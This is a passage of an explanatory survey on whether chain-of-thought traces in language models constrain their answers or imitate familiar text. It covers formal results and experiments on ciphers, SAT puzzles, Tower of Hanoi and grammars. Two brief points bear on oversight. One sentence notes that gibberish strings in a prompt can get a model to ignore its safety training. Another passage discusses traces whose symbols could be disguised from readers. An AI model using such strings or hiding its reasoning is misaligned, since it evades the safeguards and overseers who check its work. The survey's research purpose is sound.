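Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. On a version of the cups problem, networks without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options, while networks that wrote the intermediate orders solved it. These networks might have done better only because their training examples included the intermediate results. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a third group of networks to predict the same results, but never gave the results back to them as input. That helped somewhat on easier tasks such as adding modulo 7. On the cups problem and two other tasks that probably have no shortcut, the networks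 with a real trace did far better, especially when they had few layers. With a trace, a single layer was enough for one of these tasks, repeated squaring.

This is good evidence that the benefit came from reading the results back in. But the researchers chose the steps, and each network learned only one task, so the experiment can't show what a general-purpose model does with steps it chooses itself.

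### Probabilities and Turing machines

Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, object that comparing language models with Turing machines is a "category error". In the usual theory, a Turing machine accepts or rejects an input, while a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. A fair comparison needs a *probabilistic* Turing machine, which chooses some moves at random, so its possible outputs also have probabilities.

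Nowak and colleagues treat the trace as extra text that a simple program deletes at the end. The probability of an answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that lead to it. If only two traces lead to the answer "Ben and Cal," with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the answer's probability is 0.7. Two models count as equivalent if they assign the same probability to every final output, even if their traces differ.

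Writing things down also helps a model produce sequences with the right probabilities. For example, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. A model has to generate sequences of tosses with the same probabilities. If it can write only the tosses, it has to keep estimating which coin is in use. After three heads in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the first coin. These odds can grow without limit, so a network with a fixed number of internal states eventually can't keep track of them. But if the model can start by writing "first coin" or "second coin" at random, it only has to look up that note before each toss. The tosses still have exactly the right probabilities after the note is deleted.

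The note about the coin records an arbitrary choice, not a deduction, but it still constrains every later token. This matters for the constraint account because a line in a trace can hold state that the model uses without being a step in an argument.

Nowak and colleagues prove that transformers with written steps can represent exactly the same probability distributions as probabilistic Turing machines. The result requires numerical precision that grows with the length of the computation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They do not claim that training would produce such a model.

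### A backtracking search as a trace

The most direct formal case for the constraint account comes from Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*. They build a transformer whose trace is a search for a solution to a logic puzzle. The puzzles are *3-SAT* problems, lists of rules in which each rule offers up to three options and at least one option must hold. The dinner puzzle fits this format if we rewrite "if Ann comes, Cal comes" as "not Ann, or Cal". For that puzzle, the search goes like this (Pan and colleagues' network writes numbers and special symbols instead of English):

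> Suppose Ann comes. So Cal comes. Contradiction, go back. Ann stays away. So Ben comes. So Cal comes. Every rule holds.

To choose each step, the network counts the options in each rule that the current guest list still allows. If a rule has none left, the list contradicts it. If a rule has only one left and the guest it concerns is still undecided, that option must hold.

| Guest list so far | Ann or Ben | Not Ann, or Cal | Not Ben, or Cal | Not Ann, or not Cal | Next step |
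| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Suppose Ann comes |
| Ann comes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | So Cal comes |
| Ann and Cal come | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Contradiction, go back |
| Ann away | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | So Ben comes |
| Ann away, Ben comes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | So Cal comes |
| Ann away, Ben and Cal come | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Every rule holds |

In the second row, two rules each have only one option left, and the two options require opposite things of Cal. The network writes one of these options, and the conflict appears in the next row.

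Each count is a sum of products of zeros and ones, which attention can compute for all the rules at once, so the longest possible trace depends on the number of guests but not on the number of rules. The network needs seven layers. It reads the current guest list from the tokens written since it last backtracked, so the "Cal comes" in the failed branch stays in the text but no longer has any effect.

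The constraint account is literally true of this network, which we know because Pan and colleagues specified how it works. If someone changed the line "Ann stays away" to "Ann comes", the network would infer that Cal comes and reach a contradiction. Since the changed line isn't marked as a supposition, the network would have no supposition left to take back. It would wrongly conclude that no guest list works, though that conclusion would follow from the altered line.

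Pan and colleagues then turned the construction into a working transformer and tested it on random problems with 4 to 20 variables (the equivalent of guests), and it got every one right. Their proof allows a trace of up to p × 2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. The longest traces in the tests stayed within 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables, because most steps were forced and few suppositions failed.

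### How long must the search be?

Pan and colleagues write that their construction needs exponentially many steps in the worst case "as implied by the NP-hardness of SAT". But even if P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out only methods that always finish in polynomial time, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. Researchers have filled this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on some problems with n variables, for some fixed c above zero.

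That hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic followed with a proof of its own. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial, which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c above zero. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, there is also a transformer that could run this algorithm as its trace. None of the expressive-power theorems above relied on the hypothesis.

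Fortnow points out that the results that did rely on it may still be true. Pan and colleagues' conclusion about their own construction is an example. Logicians have known since the 1980s of 3-SAT problems on which this kind of backtracking search takes exponentially many steps, whatever order it tries the variables in. Their proofs don't depend on any hypothesis about other methods.

The new algorithm is unlikely to shorten real traces. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent is at least n for every n from 16 to 65,536, so in that range the bound is no better than the time it takes to try every possible guest list. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the method behind most practical solvers. CDCL extends the same backtracking search by deriving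 a new rule from each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake.

Whether traces of polynomial length are enough for every 3-SAT problem is the P versus NP question in another form, because Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. A related conjecture about circuits that add and multiply, VP ≠ VNP, was settled in November by proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but proving it doesn't settle P versus NP.

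### What trained networks learned

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training might never find them. Pan and colleagues tested this by training ordinary small transformers, with up to about 160 million parameters, on half a million problems with correct search traces. The problems had 6 to 10 variables for some networks and 11 to 15 for others.

The tests were hard to pass by recognising familiar-looking problems. In one set, the problems came in pairs that differed by a single token, and only one problem in each pair had a solution, so overall statistics were almost useless for telling them apart. Pan and colleagues also tested each network on problems generated differently from its training data. The networks gave the right answer at least 99.1% of the time as long as the number of variables stayed within the training range.

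Their traces were slightly less reliable. In the worst case, networks trained on unbalanced problems with 11 to 15 variables and tested on the paired problems gave 99.8% correct answers but only 86.1% fully correct traces. About 14% of the outputs therefore had a right answer but at least one illegitimate step, even though the networks were trained only on correct searches. Some of these errors may have been harmless, since a search can recover from a bad step, and a bad step doesn't matter in a branch that fails anyway.

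When the number of variables went above the training range, performance fell "drastically". Unfamiliar symbols can't explain the drop, because Pan and colleagues had shuffled the variable numbers during training so that all twenty appeared. The networks could solve new kinds of problem of a familiar size, but had not learned a search that works at any size.

Pan and colleagues think this fits their theory, since their construction needs a larger network for more variables. That explanation seems weak, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one design for inputs of any length and could run the same search. A more ordinary explanation is that longer problems put tokens at positions that did not occur in training, where networks often perform poorly. The result gives some support to the prediction account, but it comes from small networks that were trained to copy traces. Large reasoning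 models, which are also trained on whether their answers are right, need to be tested separately.

### Steps that no one can read

A network can learn to search without writing a trace that people can follow. People can easily read Pan and colleagues' traces after translating the symbols, but Li and colleagues' traces are strings of 0s and 1s that readers can't interpret without the circuit hidden in the position codes. Both networks store intermediate results in the text and use them later.

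Nowak and colleagues give the trace a separate alphabet from the answer, so someone could disguise its symbols, like the Catalan numbers in Levy and colleagues' example, without changing any answer. But the network still needs the information those symbols carry. If it wrote a row of dots instead, it would get extra passes but no stored results. This is how Li and colleagues explain an early experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which dots did no better than answering directly.

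## What is the case that reasoning traces imitate familiar text?

The failure of a row of dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment fits both accounts, because the dots neither store results nor resemble a worked solution. Real steps may have helped because later passes used the results in them, or because they made the passage look like the kind of text in which a right answer comes next. Defenders of the prediction account prefer the second explanation.

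### Constrained imitation

For Shao and Cheng, a trace improves answers because text that looks like a worked solution usually ends in a correct one. They express this as a probability. The model draws its answer A from

P(A | question, instruction, s₁, …, s_k),

where the instruction is a phrase such as "think step by step" and s₁ to s_k are the steps.

Shao and Cheng compare this kind of imitation with behavioural cloning, a method in which a robot learns a task by copying demonstrations. A robot arm can reproduce a welder's movements without knowledge of metallurgy. Shao and Cheng's standard for true reasoning is much higher and includes combining known rules in new ways, handling symbols regardless of how they look, and solving problems whose structure differs from anything in training.

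The formula fits the opposing view equally well. Shao and Cheng call the instruction a constraint, meaning a constraint on form, but the formula makes the answer depend on everything in the steps, including their content. In the dinner puzzle, s₁ could be "So Ann does not come" or "So Ann comes", and both have the right form. Whether they lead to different answers, and to the answers the rules require, depends on the particular network. The welding comparison has the same problem. A robot that repeated the movements exactly would miss the seam if the metal were in a different place, so even a clone has to respond to the state of the work.

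Shao and Cheng report no experiment. Their table rates an imitating language model "low" on novel problems, but they label the comparison hypothetical. Their argument shows that imitation could be enough to answer familiar problems well. It also yields a testable prediction that an imitator should do badly when the structure of a problem is new.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval is about models that have also been trained with reward. He told Quanta Magazine that approximate retrieval lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the trace helps the model recall pieces of text, which the model combines into a plausible result.

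Kambhampati and colleagues put a version of this into symbols, which they call speculative. For a task T there may be some extra text PA, a "prompt augmentation", for which

P(the model solves T, given T and PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

Training teaches the model to write a suitable prompt augmentation (PA) for each task. The researchers suggest that the PA may help by bringing the problem closer to the training data, and that people need not be able to read it, since strings of gibberish in a prompt can get a model to ignore its safety training. Their group has also trained models on traces swapped between problems, and some did as well as models trained on correct traces. When a trace sounds human, the researchers think the model may be imitating "cultural routines" in its training text.

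Some evidence that reasoning traces imitate familiar text comes from moments when a model seems to change its plan. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted such a moment only if the trace contained both a typical phrase and a real change of plan. These were a minority of cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and accuracy was usually lower with a change of plan than without one. But a model may well change its plan more often on problems that are hard for it, which would lower the average accuracy of those traces even if every change helped.

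Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that "aha" can't mark a sudden insight, because the next forward pass differs from the last only by that one token. This doesn't seem to follow, since a single token can matter a great deal. In the two-coin example, a short note at the start set the odds of every later toss.

The inequality is true of any trace that helps, including a sound derivation, so the hypothesis needs a further claim about *why* the extra text helps. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he doubts a model would describe its steps before giving a solution, since this would be "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". But according to the theory of transformers, guessing the final order in one pass is the harder task for long serial problems such as the one with the cups. With five cups and a hundred rearrangements, there are 120^100 possible problems, so almost none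 of them can be in the training data. A model could retrieve the method for a single rearrangement, but if it then applied that method a hundred times, each time to the last order it had written, it would be using the trace as the constraint account describes.

### Letters in new combinations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested how well reasoning traces work on new problems. Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so the researchers trained their own networks from scratch, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, on strings of letters. The two main operations were F1, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and F2, which moves the first letter to the end. For "APPL, F1, F2", the correct trace is NCCY and the correct answer is CCYN. The prompts never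 explain what F1 and F2 do, so a network has to learn this from examples.

| Kind of test | Example of training | Example of test | Trace and answer both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar pair | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One unfamiliar operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Only unfamiliar operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

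With the new pair F2 F2, the written step was right every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong. Given APPL, a network would write PPLA with F2 still to apply, which leads to PLAP, and then give a different answer. This is the study's best evidence for the prediction account, because the answer did not follow from the line just before it.

Other failures look different. One network was trained only on F1 followed by F2, then tested on applying F1 twice to HUSP. F1 shifts each letter by 13 places, so applying it twice gives HUSP again. The network correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then wrote F2 as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it copied the familiar pair from its training. But its answer also follows from the steps it wrote, because applying F2 to UHFC gives HFCU.

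The reverse mismatch also appeared. Networks trained to apply F1 then F2 always gave the right answer when they had to apply F2 then F1, but never the right trace. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so a network could follow the old order and still arrive at CCYN. Zhao and colleagues call such traces unfaithful. But the traces may be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because a network that shifted the letters first and wrote that down would have recorded what it did, even though it disobeyed the instruction.

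To rule out this kind of luck, Zhao and colleagues added F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 does affect the result, and networks trained on only one order got nothing right in the other. Networks trained on three of the four pairs of F2 and F3 got 7% or 9% of outputs fully right on the fourth, depending on which pair was missing.

Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters. In one case, a network that had only ever applied F1 twice in a row had to apply it once. It wrote extra letters, as if to fill out a longer trace, and answered with the original string.

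Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned (trained further) two existing language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs, but on new pairs Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. The researchers conclude that reasoning in traces is a "brittle mirage" that depends on how closely a problem matches the training data.

### What the failures show

We can learn very little from the two zeros at the bottom of the table. F2 never appeared in training, and the prompt doesn't define it, so a person in the same position would score zero too. Only the new pair of familiar operations tests whether the networks can combine what they learned.

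Even there, the training did little to favor the general rule. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and training included three of them. Those three examples fit the rule "do what each symbol stands for, in order", but they fit three separate rules, one for each pair, just as well. With 24 operations there would be 576 pairs, and learning each pair separately would be far harder than learning 24 operations. So the experiment shows that networks can learn the narrow rules when the data allow it, but not that they always do.

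A further result in the same study suggests that the networks were missing something small. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a network on data from the unfamiliar combination, a share of 0.015% was generally enough for accuracy to recover quickly. For scale, there are 456,976 strings of four letters, and 0.015% of them is about 70. If a network had stored the result for every string separately, 70 examples could not have supplied the rest. Zhao and colleagues fairly describe this fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems, but a patch this small only works if the network can already apply an operation to strings in general, or can learn to very quickly.

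The tests on Llama and Qwen have a different weakness. Fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. This may have trained the models out of combining operations flexibly, and we can't tell from the results how they would handle new combinations explained in plain English in a prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

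R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

R_test is the average loss (a measure of error) on new problems, R_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how much the distributions of training and test problems differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The middle term is there because the average of any quantity between 0 and B can differ by at most 2BΔ between two distributions that are Δ apart.

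The proof does not depend on traces, language models or imitation, so the bound also covers a program that applies F1 and F2 perfectly and makes no errors on new pairs. In the experiment, training never includes the new pair, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. No loss can be larger than B, so the bound excludes no possible result. Its last term is also too small for a trained network. The term is correct for a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the examples, but a network that memorised its examples would have no training loss and could still fail on fresh ones. A second theorem derives an exponential fall in accuracy as problems get more unfamiliar, but its proof assumes that each unfamiliar element multiplies the chance of success by some factor below 1, which is already most of the conclusion.

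### Familiar steps in unfamiliar chains

A similar experiment with more operations had a very different result. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. They included one of the operations only in single-step training problems, then tested the model on multi-step problems that used it.

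With written steps, accuracy was between 94% and 99.5% on chains of three operations and between 67% and 87% on chains of nine, depending on which operation was held back. Accuracy was far lower without written steps. When rotation was held back, for instance, the model got 80% of the nine-operation chains right with written steps and 10% without them.

Liang and colleagues also prove that the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, and that the constant doesn't depend on the number of steps. The idea is that a final answer can only be wrong if some step goes wrong. A new chain of nine operations is therefore entirely unfamiliar if whole problems are compared with the training data, as Zhao and colleagues do, but every step in it may be routine if single steps are compared, as Liang and colleagues do.

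A defender of the prediction account can correctly reply that the model is still imitating, one step at a time, but this concedes most of the disagreement. If a model solves new problems by repeatedly copying a familiar step and applying it to the string it has just written, then that string is stored state and limits what comes next. In Liang and colleagues' traces, each line at first listed the current string and the operations still to do. When they removed some of this information, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

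Some of their results fit the constraint account less well, however. A model trained on three-step chains got 99.3% of new three-step chains right. If each step failed at the same rate in longer chains, it would have got 98% of nine-step chains right, but it got 79%. Each step is therefore harder in a long chain, and the most obvious explanation is that long lists of operations never appeared in training.

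Both studies used supervised training, in which a model learns to copy correct traces. Reasoning models also learn from reward, through reinforcement learning, and this may matter. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine old skills into new ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses that paper's 24 string functions and counts a test problem as new only if its combination of functions appeared in neither stage of training. It reports that supervised training often keeps a model close to the traces it has seen, while reinforcement learning substantially improves results on new combinations. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the researchers knew everything the network had trained on and rewarded only final answers. The network learned to solve problems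 that it had rarely solved before this training, even when given many more attempts.

*Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees in part. Its models could solve the separate parts of a problem, but reinforcement learning did not teach them to chain the parts together unless the earlier supervised training had included a few chains of two. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to harder chains. One plausible reason for the difference is that reward can only favour what a model already does occasionally. With 16 outputs per question, as in DeepSeek's scheme, a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time will produce a correct output for only about one question in 600. On the other questions, every output gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that training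 on isolated skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

Larger models have also done badly on some unfamiliar tasks. *COGITAO* (2025) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on puzzles that apply transformations such as rotation to a grid, and their accuracy dropped sharply on new combinations. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, chose simple rules at random. One such rule puts a 1 after each letter if the string so far has an even number of a's, and a 0 otherwise. A model receives 30 letters with all but the last digit filled in, and has to supply that digit. With or without written steps, the language models, which included GPT-5 and o3-mini, did worse than *n-gram* predictors, which look for earlier places where the last few characters occurred and copy what usually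 came next.

This result is slightly odd evidence that language models imitate, because the n-gram predictor, which only imitates, did better than they did. More importantly, Gupta and colleagues asked models to discover a rule from examples, as did the version of the COGITAO puzzles that hid the names of the transformations behind codes. The constraint account is about whether a model respects rules and results already in the text, and a model could be good at that even if it is poor at discovering rules.

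### Probable answers

Other evidence comes from tests that keep the rule fixed and vary only how ordinary the correct answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They found this pattern in several language models.

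Shift ciphers are a good test of this because decoding one takes the same work whatever the message. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In 2024, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy found that the probability of the output still affected how well models did when they wrote out their steps. Their paper's title names three factors in how well such steps work: probability, memorization and noisy reasoning.

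McCoy's group then tested o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It decoded 92% of messages correctly when the plain text was most probable, and 47% when it was least probable. The familiarity of the task mattered less than it had for older models. o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task, such as forming acronyms from the first or the second letters of words. But many of those scores were near 100%, so the researchers made the tests harder. With less probable text, o1 was better at decoding messages whose letters were shifted by 13, which is common on the internet, than by 12. It was also better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when all the words began with the same letter.

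On acronyms, o1 scored 100% for the common version and 99.9% for the rare one, yet it wrote far more tokens for the rare one. It may have needed more checking to reach similar accuracy, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hides o1's traces.

These results are from 2024, and several generations of models have followed. Later cipher tests are less direct because they did not vary the message's probability in the same way. *CipherBank* (2025) found that every model it tested made many errors on names when decoding two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so we would expect these errors if models were partly guessing.

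In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by shifting each letter back three places. The paper describes GPT-4o's reasoning as correct, but the final answer was "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but GPT-4o gave the English word "ranker" in place of the correct first word, "rakibo", which isn't English.

### Imitation or a biased procedure?

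o1's score could drop from 92% to 47% even if it still decoded more than 98% of letters correctly, so the drop doesn't show that it mostly guesses. Small errors add up over a message. If a message has 40 letters and the model decodes each one independently, a score of 92% means an error in 0.2% of letters, and 47% means an error in 1.9%.

But random slips would be as common in probable messages as in improbable ones, so these slips must lean towards familiar text. Training with reward could produce this lean, because the best possible model under its formula adds a score for correctness to the log of the text's probability before that training. Suppose the cipher makes "rakibo" 1,000 times more likely than "ranker", while "ranker" is 10,000 times more probable as text. Adding the two scores multiplies the odds, so the model favours "ranker" by 10 to 1. When the correct word is also the familiar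 one, both scores favour it and errors are rare. Such a model would show the whole effect even though it uses the cipher for every word.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways a bias toward familiar text could enter. It could affect each token the model writes, as in any system trained on text. Or, if o1 compares several chains of thought before it answers, the bias could lead it to select the one whose result looks most plausible. In the second case, every line of the selected trace might describe its steps correctly, and the bias would lie in the choice between traces.

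The cipher results are evidence against a simple version of the constraint account, in which accuracy depends only on how much work the rules require, because undoing a shift of 12 takes exactly as much work as undoing a shift of 13. But they are stronger evidence against pure imitation. A system that always wrote the most probable text would decode almost none of the least probable messages correctly, and o1 decoded nearly half of them.

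## Do reasoning models keep to the rules on large and new problems?

The cipher tests kept the rule fixed and varied how familiar the message was. Researchers can also keep the rules fixed and make the problem bigger. A program that checks guest lists against rules works as well for thirty guests as for three, only more slowly. If the later steps in a reasoning model's trace stay consistent with the results written in earlier ones, the model should behave a little like that program. Its traces should get longer as the puzzle grows, and its accuracy should fall only as small errors add up. A model that reproduces familiar solutions should fail at sizes for which it has no familiar examples.

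### Apple's puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It gave models four puzzles of adjustable size, stated all the rules in the prompt, and checked every move with a simulator. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

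The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without long traces, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and in most cases could use up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, models without long traces did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but as the puzzles grew larger, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks.

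Near that point their traces also became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The errors came at odd places, too. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made an error before move 50 with twelve.

Shojaee and colleagues call the fall in accuracy a "collapse", which suggests that something breaks at a certain size. But a constant rate of small errors would produce a similar curve. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts. If errors were independent and equally likely at each of the 255 moves, R1 got 99.33% of moves right. At that rate, its results for other sizes would be:

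| Disks | Moves | Chance of a correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

So adding two or three disks can take a model from solving the puzzle fairly often to almost never, with no change in how the model works. Such slips would also explain why giving the model the procedure didn't help, since a model that already knows a procedure but makes mistakes in carrying it out gains little from reading it again.

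The early errors with twelve disks are harder to explain this way, because at a constant error rate the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the puzzle's size. The shorter traces also suggest that the models were doing something different on the larger puzzles.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the token limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials.

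The limit on output can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen concedes that accuracy fell well before the models reached that limit, and suggests that they stopped before they had to. But Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early can't explain these errors, because it would leave the list of moves incomplete without breaking the rules. The program is also weak evidence, because Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and a model could recall the whole program, as we would expect if reasoning is text prediction.

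Lawsen's other objection was right. Six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three, and Apple had counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles. Apple's revised paper drops them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. It adds that the models mostly failed River Crossing even with three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves. Claude could make 31 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but not these 11, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect this is because River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web.

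A replication with another model casts doubt on that explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only crossings that have a solution. It had little trouble with the small ones and also took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

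A boat for four makes the puzzle easy, even with a hundred pairs. One pair can take another across, come back for the next, and repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. Every actor stays with their agent throughout. The model's success shows that it can keep to the rules for about 200 moves when it can repeat a simple routine. Its trouble with the much shorter puzzles seems to come from having to search for a solution.

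Tower of Hanoi also has a simple routine, yet Gemini still failed at around eight disks. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models tended to list the moves without giving the position after each one. The network then has to work out each disk's position from the earlier moves, so part of the state relevant to the constraint account was never in the text. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues partly tested this by splitting the puzzle into short stages, each starting from a stated position, but the failures remained. The stages didn't reduce the total number of moves, though, so small errors could still add up. When two copies of the model took turns, they usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

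### Logic puzzles at their hardest

River Crossing shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A better measure is possible with 3-SAT, the kind of logic puzzle for which Pan and colleagues built a backtracking network. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) used about 5,000 random 3-SAT puzzles with at most ten variables and varied the number of rules per variable.

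In terms of the dinner party, a random rule with three options excludes one guest list in eight, because a list breaks the rule only if it gets all three options wrong. Ten guests allow 1,024 lists. With m rules, an average of

1,024 × (7/8)^m

lists survive. That is 71 lists for 20 rules, about 3 for 43 rules and 0.02 for 80 rules. With few rules, a sensible guess will often work, and with many rules, "nobody can satisfy these" is nearly always right. The hard region lies between them, at around 4.27 rules per variable. There a large puzzle is about equally likely to have a solution or not, and ordinary solvers take longest. A model that relies on surface features should do badly in this region.

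The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 dropped to about 10% when they had to find a solution or report that there was none. DeepSeek-R1 did better in the hard region than those models did in the easy ones. Among puzzles that had a solution, R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions, whereas a model that guessed should do better when there are more. R1 is V3 with further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, so this training probably explains much of the difference between them.

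R1's traces looked like a backtracking search. It tried a value, derived the consequences, and went back when it found a contradiction. It also made mistakes that matter for the constraint account. In one case it checked only 47 of 48 rules. In another it went back but kept using a value from the abandoned branch. That value was still in the text, and the network had to infer that it no longer applied. R1 also sometimes stopped before it had tried every branch. When Hazra and colleagues rephrased the puzzles as diners' likes and dislikes, its search became less orderly, although the logic was the same.

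The puzzles were small enough to solve by trying all 1,024 lists. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) used a stricter test in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. They found that most models call nearly every puzzle solvable, so they made pairs of puzzles that differ by one small edit, with only one solvable puzzle in each pair. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. Answering "solvable" every time scores 50% on ordinary accuracy but zero on pairs, where guessing at random scores 25%.

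GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time, so that figure is uncertain. Models without long reasoning were typically below 20% at 25 variables. On 2-SAT, where each rule has two options, as in the original dinner puzzle, GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables. Both kinds of puzzle use almost the same notation, but 2-SAT can be solved by a fast method that needs no long search. GPT-5's difficulty therefore seems to depend more on how much search a puzzle needs than on how its text looks, though 2-SAT rules are also shorter.

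Zhang and colleagues also translated the puzzles into questions about graphs and about packing boxes. Most models gave the same answer to the original and the translation more than 80% of the time. The constraint account predicts this agreement, but a model that always answered "solvable" would also give matching answers every time. GPT-5's agreement is more informative because GPT-5 was also mostly right on small puzzles.

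### New grammars

Models have certainly read about Tower of Hanoi and 3-SAT, so Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, tested them on new rules. They generated 200 random grammars, each a list of rules for building strings out of made-up words, and asked models whether a given string followed the rules. In a tiny example, a sentence S consists of A and B, A consists of C and D, and B consists of E and F. C, D, E and F stand for the words t43, t51, t66 and t72, so the grammar allows only the string "t43 t51 t66 t72". The real grammars had up to 500 rules that split a symbol into two and up to 500 that turn a symbol into a word, and the strings had up to 50 words.

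OpenAI's o3 got 70.4% right and o4-mini got 59.2%, while guessing would get 50%. Both were among the strongest models when the researchers ran the tests in spring 2025. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to near chance on the largest grammars.

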